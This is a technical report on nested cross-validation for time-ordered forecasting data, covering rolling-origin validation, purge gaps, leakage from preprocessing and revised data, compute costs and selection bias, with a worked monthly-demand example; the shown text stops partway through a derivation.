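# Nested cross-validation for forecasting models trained on time-ordered data

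## Forecast error, hyperparameters and cross-validation

Nested cross-validation estimates how large a predictive model's errors will be on new data when the modeller has used the available data both to choose the model's settings and to fit it. An inner loop compares candidate settings and picks the best one, and an outer loop measures the error of that pick on data not used in the comparison. Statisticians developed the method for data whose rows have no particular order, so the time-ordered data used in forecasting complicate both loops.

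Take a company that has recorded monthly demand for one product for ten years and wants to forecast the coming months. Write yₜ for demand in month t, with t running from 1 to 120. A simple model forecasts each month from the months just before it, which forecasters call lags:

ŷₜ = b₀ + b₁yₜ₋₁ + b₂yₜ₋₂ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ

The hat marks a forecast. The coefficients b are the model's parameters, and a fitting method such as least squares computes them from the data. The number of lags, p, is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that must be chosen before fitting. Another example is the strength of a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Raising p from 1 to 12 lets the model use last December's demand to forecast this December's, but the fitting method must then estimate 13 coefficients from about a hundred months of data, and some of them will partly fit noise. Tuning means trying several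 values of p and keeping the one that gives the best forecasts for months not used for fitting.

### Loss and generalisation error

A loss function turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. If the forecast is 110 units and demand is 100, the squared loss is 100 and the absolute loss is 10. Averaging over n forecasts gives the mean squared error, (1/n) Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)², or the mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ|yₜ − ŷₜ|. As *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains, squared loss favours forecasts of the mean and absolute loss favours forecasts of the median. For a spare part that sells nothing in most months and fifty units in a few, the median is zero and the mean is well above zero, so tuning under one loss may pick a different model from tuning under the other.

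Generalisation error is the expected loss on data the model has not seen. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) distinguish the error of the particular model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of the fitting procedure over many training sets of the same size from the same source. A company that will deploy one model presumably cares about the first, while somebody comparing forecasting methods cares about the second. Bates and colleagues proved that, for least-squares regression with independent, normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates the average error more precisely than the error of the fitted model. Their definitions assume that future data come from the same distribution as past data and are independent of them, and a demand series can break both assumptions.

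The loss on the fitted months is a poor guide to either version. In textbook linear regression with n independent rows, p inputs and a correctly specified model, the expected squared error on the training rows is about (n − p − 1)/(n + p + 1) times the expected error on new rows. With twelve lags as inputs, the demand series has 108 usable rows, because month 13 is the first with a full year of data before it. The ratio is then 95/121, or 0.79, so even before any tuning, the expected training error is about a fifth lower than the expected error on new rows.

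The standard remedy is to use separate parts of the data to fit, choose and test models. The modeller might fit twelve models, with p from 1 to 12, on a training set that ends at month 84, then score each on a validation set of months 85 to 102 and keep the best. That model's validation score overstates its accuracy, because the model was chosen partly by luck (this is selection bias). The modeller therefore reports its error on a third part, the test set of months 103 to 120. This error avoids selection bias only if nobody uses the test set to choose anything.

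### k-fold cross-validation

With only eighteen test months, one unusual Christmas could decide the result, and the model is trained without the most recent data. Cross-validation gets more out of a small dataset by rotating which rows are used for training and which for testing. In k-fold cross-validation, the modeller shuffles the rows, divides them into k equal groups called folds, fits the model on all folds but one, and records the losses on the fold left out. After k rounds, every row has been in a test fold exactly once, and the average of all the losses is the cross-validation score. With 108 rows and nine folds, each round trains on 96 rows and tests on 12. Setting k equal to the number of rows gives leave-one-out cross-validation.

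The score is an estimate of the true generalisation error, and it is subject to both bias and variance. Its bias is the difference between its average over many datasets of the same kind and the true error. Its variance measures how much it scatters around that average from one dataset to the next. The mean squared error of the estimate is the squared bias plus the variance, so an unbiased procedure with high variance can still give a useless estimate on the one dataset a company has.

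k-fold cross-validation has some bias because each round trains on fewer rows than the final model will have, and models fitted to less data usually do worse. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 50 observations, 500 candidate inputs and a penalty fixed in advance, the true average error was 2.37 and ten-fold cross-validation gave 2.61 on average. With 100 observations the figures were 1.54 and 1.61. This bias is pessimistic, shrinks as data accumulate, and is often small next to the variance. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) called cross-validation nearly unbiased but added that high variability often pays for the low bias. Their own alternative, which resamples the rows with replacement, cut the variability by about as much as a 60% larger training set would have.

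### Choosing a model and assessing it

Cross-validation can help choose a model and assess the chosen model. The lowest score used to choose a model should not also be reported as its expected error. *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) separated these two uses, and *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues, 2014) credits Stone as the first to do so clearly.

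Stone's scheme uses leave-one-out cross-validation both to choose a setting and to assess that choice. The analyst chooses the candidate setting with the lowest leave-one-out score. To assess the choice, the analyst sets aside item i, repeats the entire choice on the remaining n − 1 items, fits the model to them with the setting chosen there, and records its loss on item i. The assessment is the average of these losses over every i. Stone described the analysis as "two-deep" because the repeated choice leaves out a second item j each time.

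Stone tried the two-deep assessment on measurements from 27 Earth satellites, which two other researchers had used to estimate the shape of the Earth's gravitational field. The candidate variables came in a natural order, and he had to choose how many of the first sixteen to keep. The leave-one-out score was lowest with eight variables, at 1.17. The two-deep assessment gave 1.63, about 39% higher, and Stone read the difference as a necessary correction for having selected the variables. The correction is unreliable, though, because it comes entirely from two satellites, Dial and Peole, whose removal changed the choice to nine variables. When any of the other 25 was left out, the choice was again eight, and the two calculations give identical losses.

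The two researchers had also chosen eight variables, but by judgement, and Stone pointed out that his method could not assess their choice. To do so, he would have needed to turn them into "a memoryless machine that would slavishly follow their mental processes" and give it 27 reduced datasets. The same limit applies to the demand series. If an analyst chooses twelve lags after looking at a chart of all 120 months, no cross-validation loop can repeat that choice without the test months, and the error estimate leaves out any effect of having seen the chart.

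In the published discussion of Stone's paper, the statistician A. P. Dawid showed that, for a random sample, the leave-one-out assessment is an unbiased estimate of the average error of models fitted to n − 1 items. He also had "a worrying feeling" that its variance might not fall to zero as the sample grows, and warned against glib use of the method.

### Two procedures with one name

Krstajic and colleagues found that the literature uses "double" and "nested" cross-validation with differing meanings. They also point out that what Stone called the cross-validatory assessment of a cross-validatory choice is the same procedure that Varma and Simon proposed in 2006 as "nested cross-validation". Stone used the phrase "double-cross" for a two-stage way of choosing, in which the analyst picks the variables first and their coefficients afterwards, though later writers often associate it with the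 separation of choice from assessment.

In this report, "nested cross-validation" means tuning hyperparameters inside a loop that measures error. Bates and colleagues use the same name for a scheme that estimates how far a cross-validation score is likely to be from the true error, in order to build a confidence interval for that error. Their scheme also has an inner and an outer loop, but the inner loop does no tuning. Readers who see the term elsewhere can tell which meaning is intended by checking what the inner loop does.

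### What changes when the data have an order

Months are harder to leave out in any order than satellites are, first because neighbouring months resemble each other. If demand is unusually high in month 50, it is probably still high in month 51. The lag table strengthens this connection. With twelve lags, the rows for months 50 and 51 share eleven of their inputs, and the demand of month 50 is an input to the rows for months 51 to 62. When shuffled folds put month 50 in the test fold, most of those rows are in the training set, so the test row is hardly new to the model.

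The process that generates the data may also change over time. A series is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same, and few products have stationary demand for ten years. If demand has drifted upwards, shuffled folds let the model learn the recent level and then test it on months from the same period, which is easier than forecasting an unseen level. No way of splitting the data solves this completely. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that if an abrupt, unprecedented break occurred after the last recorded month, even a test that respects time order would grossly underestimate the error.

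A forecaster has only past data, so predicting month 50 with a model trained on months 1 to 49 and 51 to 120 is filling a gap rather than forecasting. Some models, such as exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks, cannot do this because they carry an internal state forward from month to month, and random gaps in the series interrupt it. These objections are weaker for models built purely on lags, and shuffled folds can be legitimate when the series is stationary. Statisticians have also proposed compromises such as blocked cross-validation, in which each fold is an unbroken stretch of time.

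### Forward validation

The most direct answer is to test only on months later than the training months. The forecast origin is the last month whose data a forecast may use, and the horizon, h, is the number of months from the origin to the month being forecast. With only one origin, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model beat a better one, according to the guide to greybox, a forecasting package for R. So forecasters move the origin forward and repeat the test, which is called rolling-origin evaluation, walk-forward evaluation or forward validation.

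*Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) describes the two usual forms. Both train on a window of w periods, forecast the next h, and then move the origin forward by s periods. An expanding window keeps its starting point and grows from [0, w] to [0, w + s], while a sliding window keeps its length and moves from [0, w] to [s, w + s]. The cycle repeats until the forecasts reach the end of the data. For the demand series with w = 60, h = 3 and s = 3, the cycle runs as follows.

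| Round | Expanding window trains on | Sliding window trains on | Both test on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | months 1–60 | months 1–60 | months 61–63 |
| 2 | months 1–63 | months 4–63 | months 64–66 |
| 3 | months 1–66 | months 7–66 | months 67–69 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | months 1–117 | months 58–117 | months 118–120 |

In each round the modeller refits the coefficients and forecasts three months ahead, using the model's own forecasts wherever it needs demand figures that would not exist yet. Twenty rounds yield 60 forecast errors, one for each month from 61 to 120. Moving the origin by one month at a time would yield 58 rounds and 174 errors. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, recommends this smaller step as the most comprehensive, along with test periods as long as the horizon the business needs. But the 174 errors hold less information than 174 independent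 errors would, because most months are forecast three times.

An expanding window uses all the available history, which is why *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail demand forecasting, chose it for datasets that included short weekly series. The study also reports that most practitioners prefer it. The drawback is that the first round trains on 60 months and the last on 117, so the average error combines the errors of models trained on much less data with those of a model close to the one the company will use. A sliding window keeps the amount of data constant by dropping the oldest months, which helps if demand in year one has little to do with demand in year ten. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, this makes little difference to exponential smoothing, which already gives the distant past little weight, but may help machine-learning models built only on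 lags, which have no other information about time. *Greykite* recommends whichever window best mimics how the model will run in deployment, which seems the right default.

Forecasters usually trace rolling-origin evaluation to Tashman (2000), although the idea of judging forecasts from successive origins is older. Tashman complained that researchers had argued about error measures and the selection of series without formally analysing how to run the test. He recommended rolling origins, several test periods, and recalibration, which means re-estimating the coefficients at each origin instead of keeping the old ones and only adding new observations. Makridakis (1990), in *Sliding simulation*, had already proposed choosing among forecasting methods by their accuracy on later data, separately for each horizon. His approach beat the best single method by a large margin on 111 series from the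 M-Competition, a public contest between forecasting methods.

Makridakis used later data to choose, and Tashman wrote about how to assess, so both of Stone's tasks arise in forecasting too. Respecting time order does not separate them. If the company runs the twenty rounds for every p from 1 to 12 and keeps the p with the lowest average error, each forecast uses only past data, but the choice of p depends on all sixty test months. That lowest average corresponds to Stone's 1.17, and the company still has no figure corresponding to his 1.63.

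## How nested cross-validation is run on a time series

To get that figure, the company has to choose p again inside every training set, using only months before the test months. Each test then reproduces what the company would have done at that date, which is to tune p on past data, fit the chosen model and wait for the outcomes.

### The algorithm

1. Choose the outer forecast origins and the block of test months that follows each. Fix the list of candidate settings, the loss function and a rule for breaking ties, such as preferring the simpler setting.
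2. At the first outer origin, collect the rows whose targets the company already knew on that date. These rows are the outer training set.
3. Divide the outer training set by date into several inner rounds. Each round has a run of earlier months for fitting and a block of later months for validation.
4. For every candidate setting, fit a model in each inner round, forecast the validation block and record the losses.
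5. Pick the setting with the lowest average validation loss.
6. Refit the model with that setting on the whole outer training set.
7. Forecast the outer test block once and record the losses.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 at each of the other outer origins, then average the recorded losses over all the test months. This average is the error estimate.
9. Run steps 3 to 6 again on all the data to get the model that the company will deploy.

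In symbols, the estimate from step 8 is

Ê = (1/N) Σₖ Σₜ L(yₜ, ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)

where N is the total number of test months, t runs over the test block of outer fold k, L is the loss, and ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the forecast from the model tuned and fitted in that fold. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the same formula for data without time order. Only the make-up of the training and test sets changes for a time series. The outer score escapes selection bias because the test months play no part in choosing the setting that forecasts them.

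The outer loop has to run strictly forwards in time, but the inner loop is open to some debate. In a theoretical paper, *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, Li (2026) would allow the inner loop to train on data from before and after each validation block, provided that the final check uses a later segment that was not used for selection. Forward splits in both loops are easier to defend, because the inner loop then ranks the settings on the task the company will use them for.

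### A worked example

Suppose the company forecasts one month ahead and considers ten settings, which combine 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 lags with a weak or a strong penalty. The outer test blocks are 12 months long and the first starts at month 61, which gives five folds. For the inner loop, the company takes the last 24 months of each outer training set and splits them into four validation blocks of six months.

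| Outer fold | Outer training set | Inner validation blocks | Outer test block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | months 1–60 | 37–42, 43–48, 49–54, 55–60 | 61–72 |
| 2 | months 1–72 | 49–54, 55–60, 61–66, 67–72 | 73–84 |
| 3 | months 1–84 | 61–66, 67–72, 73–78, 79–84 | 85–96 |
| 4 | months 1–96 | 73–78, 79–84, 85–90, 91–96 | 97–108 |
| 5 | months 1–108 | 85–90, 91–96, 97–102, 103–108 | 109–120 |
| Final model | months 1–120 | 97–102, 103–108, 109–114, 115–120 | none |

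In fold 1, the company takes the first setting, fits it on months 1 to 36 and forecasts months 37 to 42. It then fits the same setting on months 1 to 42 and forecasts months 43 to 48, and so on through the four blocks. The average of the 24 losses is that setting's validation score. After scoring all ten settings this way, the company might find that six lags with a strong penalty score best. It refits that model on months 1 to 60 and uses it to forecast the following year. The coefficients stay fixed during that year, but the inputs change each month. The forecast for month 65, for example, uses the actual demand of months 59 to 64, which the company would know by then.

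The inner loops take 5 × 10 × 4 = 200 fits, and the five refits bring the total to 205. Baygin and colleagues write this count as Kₒ(Kᵢ·|Λ| + 1), where Kₒ and Kᵢ are the numbers of outer and inner folds and |Λ| is the number of candidate settings. Tuning the final model takes another 40 fits, and fitting it with the best setting takes one more, for a total of 246. Flat cross-validation would fit each of the ten settings once per outer block and then fit the best one on all the data, for 50 + 1 = 51 fits.

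The extra computing time is negligible for a regression on 120 months, but it matters for slow models and long lists of settings. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a search over five hyperparameters with four values each, or 1,024 combinations, which takes 51,210 fits with ten outer and five inner folds. Trying 100 random combinations instead cuts that to 5,010 fits but may miss a narrow region of good settings. Such shortcuts are safe as long as the search starts afresh inside each outer training set. If the analyst drops poor candidates after seeing the outer scores, the test months influence the choice of model.

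Months 61 to 72 appear in the table first as a test block and later as validation and training data. This reuse is valid because those months are in the past by the third origin, at month 84. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* treats moving data from the test set to the training set as a normal part of rolling-origin evaluation.

*Nested Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Tuning*, an example in the documentation of the Python package temporalcv, provides working code for the nested loops. The script tunes a tree-based model on a simulated series of 495 rows, with three outer folds, three inner folds and 27 settings. The nested estimate of the root mean squared error is 1.08, against 0.99 for a flat search. The documentation attributes the 8.4% difference to tuning and testing on the same data, but the flat search also used shuffled folds, so its models could train on rows from after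 the test rows, and most of them had more training data than the nested ones. The example therefore can't show how much nesting matters.

### What the average describes

The five outer folds can pick five different settings, so the winning setting in any one fold is not a settled result. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026), which used nested cross-validation on job applications rather than a time series, tuned random forests to predict which hires would leave early. For one firm, the best number of inputs to consider at each branch of a tree ranged from 3 to 22 across only three outer folds. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on an R package for detecting leakage, gives a more extreme example. Its inputs were pure noise, so no penalty was better than another, and the three folds chose penalties of 0.93, 0.84 and 0.003 by chance.

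Near-ties like these are probably the most common reason the chosen p differs between folds, but a time series can have others. A training set of 108 months can support more lags than one of 60, so p may rise from fold to fold. The pattern of demand may also have changed. Five choices are too few to tell these explanations apart confidently, although a steady rise from two lags to twelve seems more likely than an erratic sequence to result from the extra data.

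So the average estimates the error of the whole procedure that leads to the final model, including the tuning, rather than the error of the six-lag model. Nested cross-validation never produces a single best setting, as Wainer and Cawley (2018) point out in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. In the worked example, the procedure is to score the ten settings on the last 24 months, keep the best, refit, and use the model for a year.

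Because the windows expand, the average also mixes results from models trained on 60 to 108 months of data. The final model is trained on 120 months, so the average will make it look somewhat worse than it is if demand is stable. Li adds that short training sets can also distort the tuning, because complex models gain more from extra data and so look worse than they should when data are scarce. In the first inner round of fold 1, a twelve-lag model has to estimate 13 coefficients from 24 usable rows. It will probably forecast less accurately than a simpler model there, even if it would be more accurate with ten years of data.

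Step 9 repeats the tuning on all 120 months because the deployed model should come from the procedure that the outer loop tested. The temporalcv example instead gives the final model the most common value of each hyperparameter across the folds, which is risky when hyperparameters interact. Suppose tuning selects twelve lags with a strong penalty in two folds, and two, three and six lags with a weak penalty in the other three. The most common number of lags is twelve and the most common penalty is weak, so the company would deploy twelve lags with a weak penalty. That combination was not selected in any fold and is the most likely to fit noise. In the worked example, the tuning in the folds also uses less data, and older data, than the company now has.

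### The purge gap

The example so far has a horizon of one month. Suppose instead that the company forecasts three months ahead, with a model that goes straight to the target month:

ŷₜ₊₃ = b₀ + b₁yₜ + b₂yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ₊₁

Each training row now pairs the inputs available at origin t with the demand in month t + 3. At the end of month 60, the latest rows look like this.

| Origin of row | Target month | Does the company know the target at the end of month 60? |
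|---|---|---|
| 57 | 60 | yes |
| 58 | 61 | no |
| 59 | 62 | no |
| 60 | 63 | no, this is the forecast to make |

Rows 58 and 59 have origins in the past but targets in the future, so the company has to remove them from training. In general, h − 1 rows must be removed, and the space they leave is called the purge gap. This step is easy to miss because the spreadsheet is complete by the time anyone runs the test. A script that trains on every row before row 60 will run without an error, even though it uses two demand figures that were not yet available at row 60.

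As Li states the rule, a row with origin s is usable at time t only if s + h ≤ t. He calls this a gap of h because the last usable origin is three months before the forecast origin. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, which documents a free forecasting application, counts the deleted rows instead and gets a gap of h − 1. Both counts give the same training set, but anyone entering a gap into a software package should check which one it expects. Users of 4Cast Lab have to set the gap themselves.

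The inner loop needs the same gap. If an inner validation block starts with a forecast issued at month 48, rows 46 and 47 must be removed from the inner fitting set. The last forecast the company can use for validation is the one issued at month 57, because at month 60 it can't yet score later ones. Without the inner gap, the outer score still correctly measures the chosen model's error, but the inner loop may choose a worse setting because, as Li notes, picking the best of many configurations favours whichever one best exploits a leak.

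In *Temporal Graph Learning for Forecasting Invoice-Network Liquidity Exposure* (2026), a study of unpaid invoices, each test year followed a six-month block used to calibrate the model's forecasts. The study created gaps at both boundaries by removing training rows whose target period ran into the calibration block and calibration rows whose target period ran into the test year.

A model that forecasts month 61 and then uses that forecast to predict months 62 and 63 needs no purge gap, because its training targets are all one month ahead and the company already knows them.

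Some studies use much longer gaps. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) removes 140 trading dates before each validation block and another 140 before each test block, although its longest horizon is 20 days. Its rule for setting the gap also includes the longest window of past data used to compute an input, 60 days, so that training and test rows share no raw data. This seems stricter than necessary for forward validation. When the company actually forecasts month 61, its inputs will overlap with its training data, and its model will have been trained on the most recent usable months. A test that leaves out half a year of recent history measures the error of a more out-of-date model than the one the company will use.

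### The embargo

Financial analysts often combine purging with an embargo, which removes more training rows just after each test block. Li traces purging to a 2018 book by Marcos López de Prado, who proposed the two together for a form of blocked cross-validation that trains on both sides of the test block. The embargo deals with slower effects than the overlaps that purging removes, such as a market taking several days to react to an event in the test period. With 1,000 daily rows and a 5% embargo, the analyst drops the 50 rows after each test block.

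Researchers mostly choose the purge and embargo lengths by judgement. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) set both to 21 days, about one month of trading. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) purged five days on each side of the test block. For some analyses it used a single split by date instead, because a practitioner would never train on data from after the forecast.

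In forward validation, the embargo removes no rows because no training row comes after the test block. It matters only if the modeller uses two-sided splits in the inner loop.

### Steps to repeat inside each training set

Splitting the rows by date is not enough if an earlier step has already mixed them. 4Cast Lab's software therefore estimates everything that needs estimating on the training rows, and does so again inside each fold. In the worked example, it prepares the data separately for each of the 200 inner fits and again for the five refits.

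| Step | The leak, if done once on all 120 months | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The mean and spread reflect later demand | Compute both on the training months and apply them unchanged to later months |
| Imputation (filling in missing values) | A gap in month 58 gets a value based partly on months 61 to 120 | Fill gaps from the training months only |
| Feature selection | An input survives because it happens to match demand in the test months | Repeat the selection on each set of training months |
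| Decomposition | The trend in month 60 depends on months 61 onwards | Decompose again at each origin, using data up to that origin |
| Early stopping | The test block decides how long training lasts | Stop on a late slice of the training months |

These leaks differ greatly in size. Gogas measured three of them on synthetic data. Filling gaps and trimming outliers on the whole training period, instead of inside each fold, changed the cross-validation scores by 0.03 or less. Feature selection had a much larger effect. With 80 rows and 120 inputs of noise, selecting the inputs once gave an AUC of 0.77, while repeating the selection inside each fold gave 0.42. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A modeller who saw only the 0.77 would have thought a model with no predictive ability was quite good.

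Decomposition creates a problem particular to time series. Many forecasters split a series into a slow trend and several faster cycles, forecast each component and add the forecasts together. If they decompose the full series before dividing it into training and test periods, the components for past months contain information about the future, because the usual methods compute each month's components from both earlier and later values. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites fifteen publications that did this. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that the leak occurs with one popular method, the empirical wavelet transform. The usual remedy is to decompose again at every origin, which *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) calls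 walk-forward decomposition. *VMDNet* (2025), a method for forecasting electricity demand, goes further and decomposes each input window separately, so no later value can affect the components.

Early stopping is a form of tuning that is easy to overlook. A neural network trains in repeated passes over the data, and the modeller ends training when the loss on held-out data stops falling, so the number of passes is a hyperparameter chosen on those data. The Hopfield study set aside the last 20% of each training fold for this purpose. The refit in step 6 is supposed to use the whole outer training set, which leaves no held-out data for deciding when to stop. The modeller can either hold back a late slice again or reuse the number of passes found in the inner loop, and should do the same for the final model.

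Neural networks for forecasting usually train on short windows of consecutive values, and building these windows before rather than after splitting the data can affect the measured error. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) compared the two orders on a series of 1,462 daily temperatures. In ten-fold cross-validation, building the windows first lowered the apparent error by up to 20.5%, from 2.89 to 2.30 degrees. With splits by date, the effect was typically under 5%. The study used a single series and one type of network, and its "clean" ten-fold test still trained on days after the test days. One would expect a small effect with date-ordered splits, because an early test window that reaches back into the training period contains only values that a forecaster would have.

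*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that when a company trains one model on many products, the training part of one series may cover the test period of another if the series do not line up in time. If a cold spell raised demand for two related products, the model could learn about the rise from the first product's data and then appear to predict it for the second. Cutting every series at the same calendar date prevents this.

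### Revised data

All these precautions assume that the figure now on file for month 60 is the one the company had at the end of that month, but often it isn't. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the example of official employment statistics, where the estimate for January may have one value in February, another in March and a very different one after the annual revision. A table downloaded today contains the later values, so a test that uses it gives the model information from after the forecast origin, however carefully the modeller splits the rows. Company data have the same problem when staff correct orders or book returns weeks later.

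The solution is to use vintages, which are copies of the data as they stood on particular dates. ALFRED, an online archive of economic data, stores them for many American series. Ahmed's rule is to rebuild every training row from the vintage available at that row's own origin. The row for month 40 keeps the inputs that a forecaster had in month 40, even when the model trains on data up to month 60. Replacing them with the month-60 vintage would use no future information, but it would train the model on cleaner inputs than it will get in practice.

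The modeller must also choose which version of the target to forecast. A first-published figure can enter the training set as soon as it appears. If the target is the figure as it stands 180 days after publication, which is Ahmed's default, the row can't be used until then, and each training set loses about six more months of recent data. The delay acts like a longer purge gap in both loops.

Ahmed ran the software only on synthetic data, so we can't tell from the proposal how much revisions distort error estimates for real series. He also points out that using vintages does not prevent leakage through a pretrained model. If the company downloads a forecasting model trained on a large collection of series, that collection may have included the revised values or the test period itself.

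Many companies keep no vintages. They can start saving a dated copy of their data each month, but for past years they can only estimate how large corrections usually are and treat the error estimate as optimistic.

### Windows, refits and inner splits

The algorithm leaves several choices open, and they greatly affect how much computation it needs. The following counts, which exclude the final model, show this for the worked example.

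| Design | Test months | Fits |
|---|---|---|
| Flat cross-validation | 60 | 50 |
| Nested, four inner blocks | 60 | 205 |
| Same, with the chosen model refitted every month | 60 | 260 |
| Same, with the tuning repeated every month | 60 | 2,460 |
| Nested, one inner block | 60 | 55 |
| One outer fold, four inner blocks | 12 | 41 |
| One training, one validation and one test period | 12 | 11 |

**Expanding or sliding windows.** The worked example uses expanding windows. For a sliding window, the company would have to choose a length, and the right one depends on the series. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) tried windows of 60 to 360 months on monthly inflation. Accuracy improved strongly between 60 and 120 months, and windows of 120 to 240 months did well. On stock-market volatility, windows of 250 to 1,000 observations and an expanding window all performed nearly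 equally well. Theoretical criteria for the length also exist, such as the one Djogbenou (2026) derived for one family of economic forecasting models in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*. A simpler way is to choose the length in the inner loop, as another hyperparameter. With only 120 months of data, the company has little to discard, so an expanding window is the sensible starting point unless it knows of a structural break.

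**How often to refit.** The test should refit models on the same schedule the company will use. If the company plans to refit every month, a test with yearly refits may overstate the error, though the difference may be small. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) tested ten models, each trained on thousands of retail series at once, with schedules ranging from weekly refits to none for a year. The accuracy of the central forecasts barely changed, and most models lost less than 5% even without any refit. Monthly refits often cut computing time by 75% compared with weekly ones. Forecasts of the range of possible demand worsened slightly more on one of the two datasets. A companion study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), found that forecasts were as stable or more stable from one origin to the next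 when models were refitted less often.

These results may not carry over to the company's single series. Both retail datasets had stable demand patterns, and a year of new data adds little to a model that has already learned from thousands of products. At month 60, another twelve months would increase the company's data by a fifth. The 2025 retail study also kept the hyperparameters fixed, so it did not test how often to repeat the tuning. Refitting the chosen model every month adds only 55 fits in the example, which seems like little extra computation for matching the real schedule. Retuning every month adds 2,255 fits and would make sense only if the company intends to do it in practice.

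The inner loop can use one validation block or several. In *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) used a single holdout, the most recent observations in each outer training set, to limit computation. They say this is common even when the outer loop has many folds. It suits their problem because one stretch of time contains forecasts for many series. A company with one product would get only six validation errors from a six-month holdout, all from the same half of the year, and might well choose a setting that works only in summer. A single twelve-month block would at least cover every season, and four six-month blocks would cover each season twice. For one series, using several blocks is worth the extra 150 fits.

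The familiar split into training, validation and test periods is nested cross-validation with one fold in each loop. Li similarly treats a single holdout at the end of the data as the one-block case of forward validation. The split keeps tuning and testing apart just as well as the full procedure and needs only 11 fits. However, the company would have twelve test errors instead of sixty, all from one year, and it couldn't tell whether another year would have led to a different setting. That can be a reasonable trade-off for a model that takes days to train or a dataset with thousands of series. With 120 months of demand for one product, the full procedure takes so little computation that the company has no reason to settle for the single split.

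## Theory: why the score of a tuned model is too good

Selection bias arises because the setting with the lowest validation score is usually lucky as well as good, and it is easiest to see when the settings do not differ at all. Suppose the company tries K settings that all have the same true error, E, and each validation score is as likely to fall below E as above it. With two settings, as with two coin tosses, the chance that at least one score falls below E is 3/4. With K settings it is

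P(lowest score < E) = 1 − (1/2)ᴷ

Varma and Simon (2006) give this formula in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. For ten settings, the probability is 99.9%. The formula assumes that the settings have equal true errors, that the scores have E as their median, and that the scores are independent of each other. Varma and Simon don't state the last assumption. It rarely holds, because the company scores every setting on the same months, and an unusual Christmas makes all the scores worse. If the noise is normally distributed and every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, the probability for 20 settings drops from almost 1 to about 0.73.

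### How large the bias is

Write the score of setting j as E + σzⱼ, where zⱼ is a draw from the standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the draws are independent,

expected lowest score = E − σ·c(K)

where c(K) is the average of the largest of K standard normal draws. For 20 settings c is 1.87, so with σ = 0.05 the lowest score lies on average 0.093 below the truth. If the true error is 1.00, the company will on average read 0.907, even though all 20 settings are equally good.

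Correlation between the settings' scores makes the bias smaller. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the noise in each score is the sum of a part shared by all the scores and a separate part with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). The shared part averages to zero and doesn't affect which setting is selected, so only the separate part creates bias, and the bias is σ√(1 − ρ)·c(K). With ρ = 0.9, the bias for 20 settings falls from 0.093 to about 0.03.

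| Settings tried | c(K) | Bias, independent scores (σ = 0.05) | Bias, correlation 0.9 (σ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.077 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.093 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.125 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.162 | 0.051 |

The bias grows in proportion to the noise but only slowly with the number of settings. Going from 100 settings to 1,000 raises the bias by less than a third. For large K, c(K) is roughly √(2 ln K), though this is about 30% too high at K = 20. *MadEvolve* (2026), which had language models repeatedly rewrite trading strategies, used σ√(2 ln K) as a ceiling on what luck alone could have produced over K attempts, and concluded that luck was unlikely to explain its results.

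Since the number of settings matters so little, the main danger is noise in the scores, which is greater for short series. The standard deviation of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent losses in it. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes a rule for traders based on this relation, the minimum backtest length. Traders measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its variability. Among 20 strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero, the best would have an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.87 after a one-year test and 0.93 after a four-year test.

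For the demand series, we can roughly estimate the size of this bias. If forecast errors are normal, the squared loss for one month has a standard deviation of 1.41 times its mean. The average over the 60 test months then has a standard deviation of 18% of the true error. With ten equally good settings and a correlation of 0.9 between their scores, the lowest flat score would be about 9% too low on average. With 240 test months, it would be about 4% too low. These figures assume that the losses in different months are independent. Losses in neighbouring months are often similar, which makes the scores noisier than these figures assume.

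### When the settings differ

The normal distribution and the equal true errors are needed only to calculate a size. Let mⱼ be the score of setting j and μⱼ its true error, and suppose each score is right on average. The lowest score is never above any mⱼ, so its average can't be above any μⱼ, including the smallest:

E[min(m₁, …, m_K)] ≤ min(μ₁, …, μ_K)

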